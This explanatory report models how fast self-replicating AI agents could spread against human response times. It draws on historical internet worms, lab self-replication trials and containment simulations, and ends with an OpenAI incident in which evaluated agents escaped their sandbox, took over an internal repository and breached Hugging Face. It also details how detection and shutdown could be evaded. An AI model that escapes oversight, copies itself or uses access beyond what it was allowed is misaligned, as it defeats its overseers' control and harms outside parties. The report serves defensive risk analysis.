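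Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens when agents collaborate on making more agents. Without collaboration, R in their model is κq/μ (the success rate times the agents added per success, divided by the fraction lost per attempt), whatever the population size. With collaboration, all N agents share one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κN agents if it does. The growth equation becomes

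dN/dt = N · (κp(N) − μ)/τ

where τ is, as before, the average duration of an attempt.

To find p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each further level of the tree solves a constant fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, but multiplies the work required. If N agents divide the search and share what they find, they can do N times as much work. The chance of failure then falls as a power of N:

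p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate at a tested population size N_ref, and β measures how much collaboration helps. The population grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, while growth requires 20%. The tested population therefore declines. They set β at 0.035, so doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by 2.4%, for instance from 90% to 87.8%. With repeated doubling, the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Any larger population grows, although no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect.

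The next table applies their example to attempts that take 45 minutes, with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

| Population | Chance of success | Pace of change at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | halves in 5.2 hours |
| 100 | 16% | halves in 12 hours |
| 463 | 20% | steady |
| 1,000 | 22% | doubles in 24 hours |
| 10,000 | 28% | doubles in 6.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 34% | doubles in 3.8 hours |

This population's doubling time changes as it grows. Assuming that D stays at the value measured at 1,000 agents predicts 10,000 agents after 81 hours, but in the model the population reaches that number after 38 hours. The basic formula for the deadline would therefore overstate the time a response team has by more than a factor of two.

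The threshold can also help defenders. With a constant doubling time, a shutdown that stops 600 of 1,000 copies delays the lineage by little more than one doubling. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, however, the remaining 400 are below the threshold, so they would be expected to die out. This works only if the survivors are no better at copying after the shutdown than the model assumes.

The threshold is very uncertain because small changes in β move it a long way. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software security tasks and obtained values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, those values put the threshold between 88 and about 1,800 agents. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can start more agents.

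Whether a population can grow also depends on how its agents collaborate. If a shared communication channel limits how much useful work the agents can do together, β may have to exceed a minimum before any population can grow. If coordination hinders large populations, there can also be a size above which they no longer grow. In one such variant, populations grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

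Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model, not a precise forecast. It assumes that machines and credentials never become scarce and that the fraction of agents lost is the same at every population size. If larger groups were easier to detect, that fraction would rise as the population grew, which could prevent takeoff. If the response team had a fixed capacity, the fraction would fall as the population grew, which could create a threshold even without collaboration.

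They also do not estimate whether any current population of agents is near a threshold. They propose increasing deployments gradually, measuring success rates at each size, and repeating the measurements for every generation of models. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents.

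## What internet worms showed about reaction time

Several internet worms have copied themselves faster than people could respond, and researchers timed some of these outbreaks closely. The table covers four outbreaks. Witty's doubling time is an estimate from its scan rate, and the figure of 6,000 machines for the Morris worm began as a guess.

| Worm | Machines infected | Doubling time | Most of the spread over after | What defenders did |
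|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | up to 6,000 | not measured | hours | posted a first fix after 13 hours |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | 23–26 minutes | under 14 hours | blocked it locally the same day, patched over weeks |
| Slammer (2003) | at least 75,000 | 6–8.5 seconds | 10 minutes | began filtering widely within an hour |
| Witty (2004) | about 12,000 | 4–12 minutes | 45 minutes | filtered and cleaned up over the following hours |

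### The Morris worm

In November 1988, a worm spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), dates the first trace of the worm to 5:02 pm on 2 November, on a machine at Cornell University. By 11 pm it had reached Stanford, MIT, Maryland and Berkeley. Some time after 10 pm, people at MIT's Media Lab noticed strange processes, assumed they were a local fault, killed them and went out for dinner. They worked out only afterwards that the program was arriving by email.

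The first public warning went out at 2:28 am, nearly nine and a half hours after the launch, and the first fix followed just before 6 am. Both travelled by email, which some sites had shut off to protect themselves. Another warning, sent at 3:34 am with three steps for stopping the spread, sat on a relay for 20 hours and took six more hours to reach MIT. Defenders responded more slowly because they relied on the network under attack to share warnings and fixes.

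The US Congress's audit office found that most sites had removed the worm after two days, and that the response was harder to coordinate because no central body was responsible for internet security (GAO, 1989). *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes disruption lasting many days.

The count of 6,000 comes from an interview in which MIT staff guessed that the worm had infected 10% of their 2,000 machines. Reporters applied the same percentage to the whole internet. If the count is roughly right and the worm had infected that many machines by the time of the first fix, the number of infected machines doubled about once an hour on average. That is slower than the AI replication times in the earlier examples, but people still needed half a day to produce a fix.

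### How random scanning sets the growth rate

The three later worms found new machines mainly by trying internet addresses at random. There were 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If each copy tries s addresses per second and M machines are vulnerable, a fraction M/2^32 of its attempts finds one. At the start of an outbreak the growth rate is therefore

r = s · M/2^32

Doubling either the scan rate or the number of vulnerable machines halves the doubling time. Later, more scans hit machines that are already infected, so growth slows, following a logistic curve.

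Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this curve to Code Red's scanning and found that each infected server initially compromised about 1.8 others per hour. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, used 1.6. Those rates give doubling times of 23 and 26 minutes, using D = ln 2/r.

At the observed 11 probes per second, with 359,000 vulnerable machines, the scanning formula predicts an r of 3.3 per hour, about twice the fitted rate. Perhaps many of the machines were not online at the same time, or scanned more slowly than the ones researchers observed. Either way, the formula is more useful for showing how growth depends on s and M than for predicting D from a few measurements.

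Later papers often give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. That figure appears instead to be the average time a copy took to find its next machine, since it is almost exactly 60 minutes divided by 1.6, the number of machines each copy found per hour.

### Code Red

The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July 2001 and did little harm. Every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated attempts older ones had already made, and the worm spread linearly. On 19 July a version appeared that gave each copy its own random list. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in under 14 hours.

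Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the outbreak by monitoring traffic to a large block of unused addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact such addresses, so almost all the traffic they receive comes from scans or side effects of attacks. They saw the new version start spreading at about 10:00 UTC and new infections peak at more than 2,000 machines a minute around 16:30. At 16:30, a filter placed on a campus router to relieve congestion cut off their main source of data, so they relied on sampled records for the rest of the day.

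The outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, not because defenders stopped it. By then it was running short of new machines to infect. Local blocking had protected only parts of the internet.

Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June, more than three weeks before the outbreak. To see how quickly people installed it, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the infected machines every day from 24 July. For the first week, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and a forecast that the worm would return on 1 August. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

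When the worm returned, Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth rate of 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of about an hour. Because the growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they inferred that fewer than 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. But the survey found about two-thirds still unpatched, and Moore and colleagues counted 275,000 infected addresses that day, three-quarters of the July total. The worm did spread more slowly, but the estimate based on its growth rate seems to have overstated how much patching had been done.

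### A forecast of worms too fast for people

Staniford and colleagues then asked how much faster a worm could spread. In the growth model, a worm can spread faster in three ways. Each copy can scan faster, which raises r. The outbreak can begin on many machines at once, which raises N₀. Copies can also avoid repeating one another's attempts, which keeps growth close to exponential until few machines are left to infect.

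The number of machines a worm starts from matters because most of the time it takes to spread passes while the outbreak is still small. A worm that starts from one machine needs about 13 doublings to reach 10,000 machines and only five more to reach 300,000.

They simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines. Raising the scan rate from 10 to 100 addresses per second cut the time to infect nearly all of them to under an hour, and adding the other two changes cut it to about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm starting with a nearly complete list of its targets would take less than 30 seconds, but they calculated this from transmission times rather than simulating it.

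"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" also considered slow worms that spread only through connections people were making anyway. Their doubling time would be much longer, but the detection latency might be too, because they would cause almost no unusual traffic. A slow worm that stays hidden for months could therefore infect more machines than a fast one.

### Slammer

Slammer confirmed the first part of the forecast within months. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute, and they put the doubling time at 8.5 seconds (±1 second). As with Code Red, the published doubling time matches 1/r, but a rate of seven per minute implies doubling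 about every six seconds.

The discrepancy makes no practical difference to a human responder. Even with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a shutdown that could reach 1,000 machines would have had to take effect within a minute and a half of the first infection.

Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because it did not wait for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Code Red spent most of its time waiting for machines to answer, whereas Slammer's scan rate depended only on how fast its host could send data. An infected machine sent about 4,000 scans per second on average in the early phase, and the fastest they observed sent 26,000.

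The Slammer worm's growth slowed early. At a constant 8.5 seconds per doubling, one copy would become 75,000 in about two and a half minutes. After about three minutes, total scanning levelled off at 55 million attempts per second because many network links were full and some networks had failed under the load. Spread over 75,000 machines, that is roughly 730 attempts per second each, less than a fifth of the early rate. On a full link, a new copy mostly takes bandwidth from existing ones, so total attempts stop rising and growth is no longer exponential, even if many vulnerable machines remain.

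People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a network port that little else depended on. The filters relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every susceptible machine was already infected. CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a Princeton University comment published soon afterwards, concluded that only a widely deployed automatic shutdown could have stopped the worm.

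The congestion at least made the worm obvious. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

### Witty

Witty infected far fewer machines, about 12,000, because it attacked the products of a single security company. By the scanning formula, a smaller M means slower growth, but a high scan rate can make up for it. Owners of less common software had considered themselves fairly safe because of their small numbers. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that infections peaked after about 45 minutes but gives no doubling time. The average scan rates it gives, 357 packets per second overall and 970 at the height of the outbreak, imply a doubling time of roughly 4 to 12 minutes.

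Witty also had a head start. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty, far too many for one copy to have found by chance. They concluded that whoever released it had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled the machines. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes their account of the sudden start. Whatever the cause, starting with 160 machines skips more than seven doublings, which would have taken Witty between half an hour and an hour and a half.

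The worm appeared the day after the company announced the flaw and the update that fixed it. It hit people who had installed security software, so carelessness doesn't explain their losses well. Twelve hours later, half the infected machines were inactive. Shannon and Moore attribute the decline mainly to the worm gradually destroying data on those machines until they crashed, though filtering and clean-up also helped.

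### How fast an automatic defence would have to be

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study, examined what an automatic system would have needed to achieve to contain a worm. Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2^32 addresses, with each infected machine probing ten addresses per second. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect an infection, pass the information to every participant and activate the defence. They counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

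"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compared two defences. *Address blacklisting* blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. *Content filtering* blocks any traffic that matches a known signature of the worm, whichever machine sends it. The paper first tested both under ideal conditions, with every uninfected machine taking part and receiving each update at the same moment.

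Blacklisting had to work within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours. Blacklisting had less time because it deals with infected machines one by one, and the reaction time starts again for each. In the simulation, a copy takes about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. If the blacklist cuts it off sooner, R is below 1 and the outbreak dies out. With a slower reaction, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine.

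A signature stops every copy at once, so content filtering only has to start before there are too many copies. The basic deadline formula gives nearly the same limit as the simulation. One percent of 360,000 machines is 3,600, which a single copy reaches after 11.8 doublings. At the simulated doubling time of 14 minutes, that takes about 2.7 hours in an average outbreak. The simulated limit is shorter, at least partly because it also has to hold for outbreaks that start unusually fast.

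For a worm ten times faster, with a looser target of 10% infected, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18. At a quarter of Slammer's early average rate, even content filtering had only two minutes, though Slammer had a smaller vulnerable population.

The results depended heavily on the ideal conditions. Moore and colleagues next mapped 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected onto the internet's 11,582 *autonomous systems*, the separately managed networks that make it up. They then simulated outbreaks in which only some of these networks filtered traffic, with a reaction time of two hours and the original scan rate. When the customer networks in 75% of autonomous systems filtered, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered instead, it infected less than 5%. Large providers carry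 traffic between other networks, so each can block far more routes.

Against a worm making 100 probes per second, filtering by the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, even with a reaction time under one second. These providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the other 1.1% are spread evenly, a worm with a doubling time of 88 seconds that can use only those paths still doubles roughly every two hours, or about eleven times a day. Past a certain point, reacting faster does not help, because the remaining growth is all on paths that the providers do not filter.

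### What carries over to AI agents

As with worms, containing an AI agent that copies itself depends on how quickly defenders react relative to its growth and how much of the network their response covers. If a few copies run where nobody takes part in the shutdown, stopping all the others within seconds only delays the agent's spread.

Slammer's speed is a poor guide to how fast an agent that copies its own model could spread, though. Slammer was only 376 bytes and fitted into one packet, and Code Red was about 4 kilobytes. A capable model may take up tens of gigabytes or, like GLM-5.2, more than a terabyte. If a copy has to receive all its weights before it can pass them on, D can't be shorter than the transfer time, even if every copy finds its next machine instantly. Over a one-gigabit connection, the transfer takes just over five minutes for a 40-gigabyte model and more than two hours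 for a terabyte. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that copies only its files and calls a hosted model.

Agents that carry their weights can also run on fewer machines, because few have suitable processors. Code Red could run on ordinary office and home computers, at about one internet address in 12,000. But the scanning formula assumes that copies search at random. An agent that reasons about where to look may find rare machines much faster than M/2^32 implies, so the formula should not be used as an upper limit on its growth.

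The greatest difference may be that a model can change its approach. Each of the three later worms depended on a fixed flaw, so a patch for that flaw protected a machine completely, and one signature could identify every copy. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy of a worm needed its own signature, content filtering would do no better than blacklisting. In their Code Red simulation, that would cut the available time from two hours to 20 minutes. An agent might try another route when one is closed, which would also make M much harder to reduce by patching. Limiting how fast each machine can contact new ones works without recognising the program, but it only slows exponential growth.

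If many copies of an agent call a hosted model with the same key, they may have a weakness that these worms did not. Revoking the key would cut off all of those copies at once, which makes it closer to content filtering than to blacklisting. But it may be a harder decision than blocking Slammer was in 2003, because almost no legitimate traffic used the port that network operators blocked.

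## How fast AI agents copied themselves in experiments

The available timings for AI agents that carry their own weights come from laboratories, where researchers built the targets and had the agents copy themselves. Researchers timed the Code Red and Slammer worms as they spread across the real internet, but no such record exists for these agents. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic has yet to see a complete rogue replicator.

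### From separate steps to complete copies

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves without human help. The systems already had access to the place where the copy would run, so the tests did not cover breaking in. One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues.

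The RepliBench tests followed a month later and split self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. Models did well at obtaining compute but struggled to install copies on it and keep access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 families, on a measure that counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass such a task about half the time. Doubling time depends on the success rate per attempt, so it can't be calculated from these scores. AISI also cautioned that success on every component task would not guarantee a complete copy.

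Three studies in 2026 tested the steps together. One measured single copies and short chains, another let an agent spread through a small network for a week, and the third used cheap household devices.

### Palisade's copying tests

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade Research. In the main set-up, the agent and its target ran in separate environments on one server, connected by a private network. The agent had to break into the target, copy a model and the software around it, and start the model there. A trial succeeded if the new model answered requests, whether or not it could copy itself. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

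The experiments made much of the task easier than it would be elsewhere. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and copy itself there. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
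| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |

The last two columns differ because some agents refused the task. Leaving refusals out makes sense if somebody releases an agent on purpose, since they can download a Qwen model and train it further to remove its refusals. The last column may be more realistic for an unmodified agent, but refusal rates varied widely. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of trials against the first target, in none of 114 against the second, and in 78% at the next stage. Air and colleagues attribute the 78% rate to a target's name in the prompt.

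Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first round of copying. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B, which would have to make any further copies itself, at a success rate of 19% or less. At 45 minutes per attempt, an Opus agent could start about 13 Qwen copies in twelve hours. That would increase the starting population (N₀) but not the rate at which the Qwen copies multiply.

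To test later generations, the researchers saved a machine that an agent had set up and started new trials from it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of trials at the second hop and 6% at the third. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse at copying. In most of these trials, the researchers' software launched the agent on the new machine. When the agent also had to arrange the launch, 2 of 32 trials (6%) produced a working copy.

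The fastest result was a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B made three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, and then the researchers ended the test. That is the pace when every hop succeeds. At a success rate of 33%, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. A chain adds one copy per hop, so 54 minutes is not a doubling time. Growth becomes exponential only if the earlier copies keep copying too.

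### From success rates to doubling times

Suppose every copy makes one attempt after another, each attempt lasts a time t, and each succeeds with probability p. After one round, N copies have become N(1 + p) on average. The number of rounds needed to double the population is ln 2/ln(1 + p), so

D = t · ln 2/ln(1 + p)

If every attempt succeeds, D equals t. The earlier examples with a doubling time of 45 minutes assumed this, but no measured success rate for a model installing itself is close to 100%.

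| Success rate (p) | Trials it comes from | D if t = 45 minutes | D if t = 30–60 minutes | Time to 1,000 copies if t = 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 1.8 hours | 1.2–2.4 hours | 18 hours |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 3.0 hours | 2.0–4.0 hours | 30 hours |
| 9% | Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 6.0 hours | 4.0–8.0 hours | 2.5 days |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 8.9 hours | 5.9–11.9 hours | 3.7 days |

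If one shutdown can stop up to 1,000 copies, the last column also shows the latest time at which a single shutdown could stop them all. A team that needs a day to respond would be too late in the first row but in time in the other three.

These estimates are very uncertain because there were few trials. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B's success rate is 22% to 47%, which puts D between 1.3 and 2.6 hours. When the agent also had to launch its successor, it succeeded in 2 of 32 trials, which is consistent with a success rate of 2% to 20% and a D of 3 to 30 hours.

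Palisade's own projection of 13,000 copies within twelve hours looks very different from the table. The formula gives almost exactly this number for a success rate of 81% and 45 minutes per attempt, so Palisade's simulator probably uses the success rate of Opus 4.6 for every generation, although the copies that Opus made were Qwen models. At a success rate of 33%, the formula gives about 100 copies after twelve hours, and at 6% it gives two or three.

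Better models could still close that gap. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of trials, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of trials. The newest of these models dates from March 2026, so an open model released since then may well do better than the Qwen models in the table. But D falls more slowly as p rises. While p is small, doubling it almost halves D. Raising p from 33% to 100% only shortens D from 1.8 hours to 45 minutes. Once p reaches 100%, a lineage can grow faster only if each attempt takes less time or copies make several attempts at once.

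The formula rests on three assumptions that the trials didn't test:

- *Failures take as long as successes.* Many probably end sooner. If a failure took ten minutes and a success 45, D at a success rate of 33% would be about an hour instead of 1.8 hours.
- *The next target is always at hand.* Each agent in the trials received its target's name. Any time a copy spends searching adds to t.
- *No copy stops.* A copy needs 1/p attempts on average to replace itself, so it has to survive for about 2.3 hours if p is 33% and 12.5 hours if p is 6%. If copies last less than that on average, R is below 1 and the lineage dies out.

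The last assumption matters most to defenders. Reliably wiping and restarting every machine each night would hardly affect a lineage with a 33% success rate, but might hold one with a 6% success rate close to the threshold.

### The comparison with a ten-day detection time

Air and colleagues conclude from their comparison with Mandiant's ten-day median detection time that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them.

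If the slowest rate in the table held for ten days, the number of copies would double about 27 times, to more than 100 million. At the fastest rate, it would double about 130 times. Even 100 million is far more than the number of reachable servers with the processors these models need. A lineage could rent machines instead of breaking into them, but at the paper's cloud prices of one to two dollars an hour for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B, 1,000 copies would cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour. Money or machines would therefore run out long before the ten days were up.

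The comparison is also weak because the ten days describe ordinary intrusions, while a growing lineage gives defenders more and more chances to notice something. Suppose a single copy that never multiplied would stay hidden for a median of ten days, and that each copy has the same independent chance per hour of exposing the lineage. The average number of new copies before detection, r/h, is then ten days divided by D. If D is 1.8 hours, that is about 133 copies, and detection comes after 13 hours on average. If D is 9 hours, it is about 27 copies, and detection comes after 43 hours on average.

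The researchers seem to be right that a purely manual response would lag behind, but there would probably be dozens or hundreds of copies at detection, not millions. However, a lineage whose traces match no monitoring rule could stay hidden for the full ten days or longer, and the number of available machines would then limit its size.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents faced one target at a time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes experiments in which an agent had to find its own way through a network. The researchers, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days.

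By the end of the week, the agent had spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was about five generations on average and seven at most.

The population grew from one agent to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. The doubling time was probably shorter at first, because spread slows when only difficult machines are left. The longest line of copies reached five generations in seven days, which suggests a similar pace of at most 33 hours per generation, compared with 54 minutes per hop in Palisade's chain.

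The models and software differed between the studies, but the search for targets probably explains much of the gap. The Toronto agent had to find out which machines existed, work out how each might be vulnerable, and drop approaches that failed. Even so, the network was easy to spread in, because every machine had at least one weakness and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones.

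In another respect, the Toronto group's results are less reassuring than Palisade's. The Toronto agent gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or nearly nine in ten. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B copied itself to only 9 of the 30 machines it controlled at the first hop. The Toronto group had written software specifically for the worm, whereas Palisade used general-purpose coding tools. Air and colleagues attribute many of their late failures to time-outs and agents running out of working memory. Better software could therefore raise p considerably without improving the model.

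The Toronto worm could also use machines too weak to run a model, because copies on them sent their requests to a model on another infected machine. This makes M, the number of usable machines, much larger than the number with powerful processors, but it may slow the copies down because more of them share each processor. If a machine running a model failed, the copies switched to another, so defenders would have to find every machine running a model to cut off the copies on weaker machines.

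### Anthropic's tests on household devices

In Anthropic's October 2026 paper *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman expect that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. They describe such an agent as hard to shut down but slow, with a doubling time of days. No single experiment showed the whole process, and it is easy to mistake the separate results for one demonstration.

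In one test, researchers checked whether cheap devices could run a capable model by connecting 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and running a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, Tom's Hardware reports. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which an agent can easily use up on a single troublesome installation.

In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. When each generation passed its notes on to the next, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study. Palisade's success rates fell from hop to hop, but its agents faced a new kind of target each time and the researchers did not set out to test inherited notes. If notes help as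 much outside the laboratory, p rises with each generation and a doubling time measured at the start is too long.

The test that came closest to self-replication used eight emulated Android devices in a data centre. An agent that started on one of them reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But the agent ran on GLM-5.2, a model far too large for such devices, which was hosted on a separate server. The agent installed a much smaller model on each device, and that model could not have continued the process. None of the other open models completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. Whoever controlled the server could therefore have stopped all further copying by switching off GLM-5.2.

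The estimate of "days" is therefore not based on watching a population double. Most of it is probably the time a slow device needs to set up a model, which Centrum.cz puts at 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. If an attempt consisted only of setup, the smaller model's population would double in 2.2 to 4 days at a 45% success rate and in 1.3 to 2.4 days at 84%. The larger model's would take at least 3 to 6 days even if every attempt succeeded. Finding and entering new devices would add to these times.

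A slow lineage of this kind could still become large. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet, infected more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every 15 devices, with the combined computing power of at most 40 high-end data-centre processors. Growing from one copy to that number would take 17 doublings, or just over a month at two days per doubling. At that rate, a shutdown that could stop at most 1,000 copies would have to take effect within 20 days.

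Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms and botnets, doubts that the experiments should be called "self-replicating". In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he said that splitting a model across many devices is unlike what a worm or virus does, and that breaking into the emulated devices was trivial. He still expects self-replicating models eventually. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have started to worry around the summer of 2027.

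### Soft targets and large transfers

Critics of the Palisade study think copying would be slower and easier to notice outside the laboratory. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert not involved in the study, pointed out that the researchers had deliberately placed the vulnerabilities. He also noted that malware has copied itself for decades and that the only new element is that a language model is doing it. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

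Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the defences of real systems and that they gave the agents an easier way in than most real applications would. Their results can be used to estimate how much this affects D. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of trials and made a working copy in 30% of those, for an overall rate of 19%. If better-protected targets cut the rate of full control to a tenth of 64% and left the 30% unchanged, p would be about 2% and D would rise from 3 hours to about 27. The number of copies could still double eight or nine times in ten days, but a response team would have far more time, and many more copies would stop before they had made a working copy.

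Transferring the model slows replication less than its size suggests. Sending the roughly 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and 2 hours 39 minutes at 100 megabits per second. In the main trials, both environments were on one server, so the data never crossed an outside network. The chain across four countries sent a smaller model between distant machines and still averaged 54 minutes per hop. On a slow connection, only attempts that get as far as copying take longer, and 35 of Qwen3.5-122B's 38 failures at the first hop came before the agent had located the model files. If each success took 2 hours 39 minutes longer and each failure still took 45 minutes, D would roughly double, from 3 hours to 6.

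Whether a transfer attracts attention depends on where it happens. In an ordinary office, a 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out, but few office computers could run the model. Servers that can run it mostly belong to organisations that work with AI, and Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine there. Their agents also moved the files in different ways, and some downloaded the model from a public site instead of copying it from the first machine, so a rule that detects one kind of transfer would miss others. On household devices, the models are smaller and hardly anyone monitors the traffic.

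Even a monitor that misses most transfers can limit the number of copies at detection. If it detects one transfer in twenty, the first alert comes after 20 transfers on average, however fast the copies multiply. Transfers that fail to produce a working copy can also trigger the alert. At the second hop, Qwen3.5-122B completed 22 transfers but produced only ten working copies, so 20 transfers would correspond to about nine working copies. Speed matters after the alert. At that hop's doubling time of six hours, a shutdown that took effect a day later would have to stop about 145 copies.

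## How long noticing and stopping have taken in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's evaluation runs had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these 1,200 found the board. Because these agents had not started one another, the incident provides no doubling time, but it does provide a dated record of how long an AI company took to notice and stop agents acting without permission.

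Agents that were already running discovered the board so quickly that an observer could have mistaken the growth for replication. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message on the main board and 76 within six. That is a doubling every 31 minutes for the first three hours, followed by growth of only 43% over the next three. More agents joined after OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July.

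### From the first message to the last checkpoint

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. They recognised that agents were using an internal software repository as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

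The agents' traffic then crashed the repository late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt repository was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

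OpenAI's next reported alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping evaluation runs at 17:37. On 20 July they connected the activity to the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's summary dates "initial containment" to 20 July, although its event log shows responders stopping the first runs the evening before.

OpenAI reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down by 23 July, but it also says that all training and use of the main model ended on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family.

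| Period | Length | Step that took the time |
|---|---|---|
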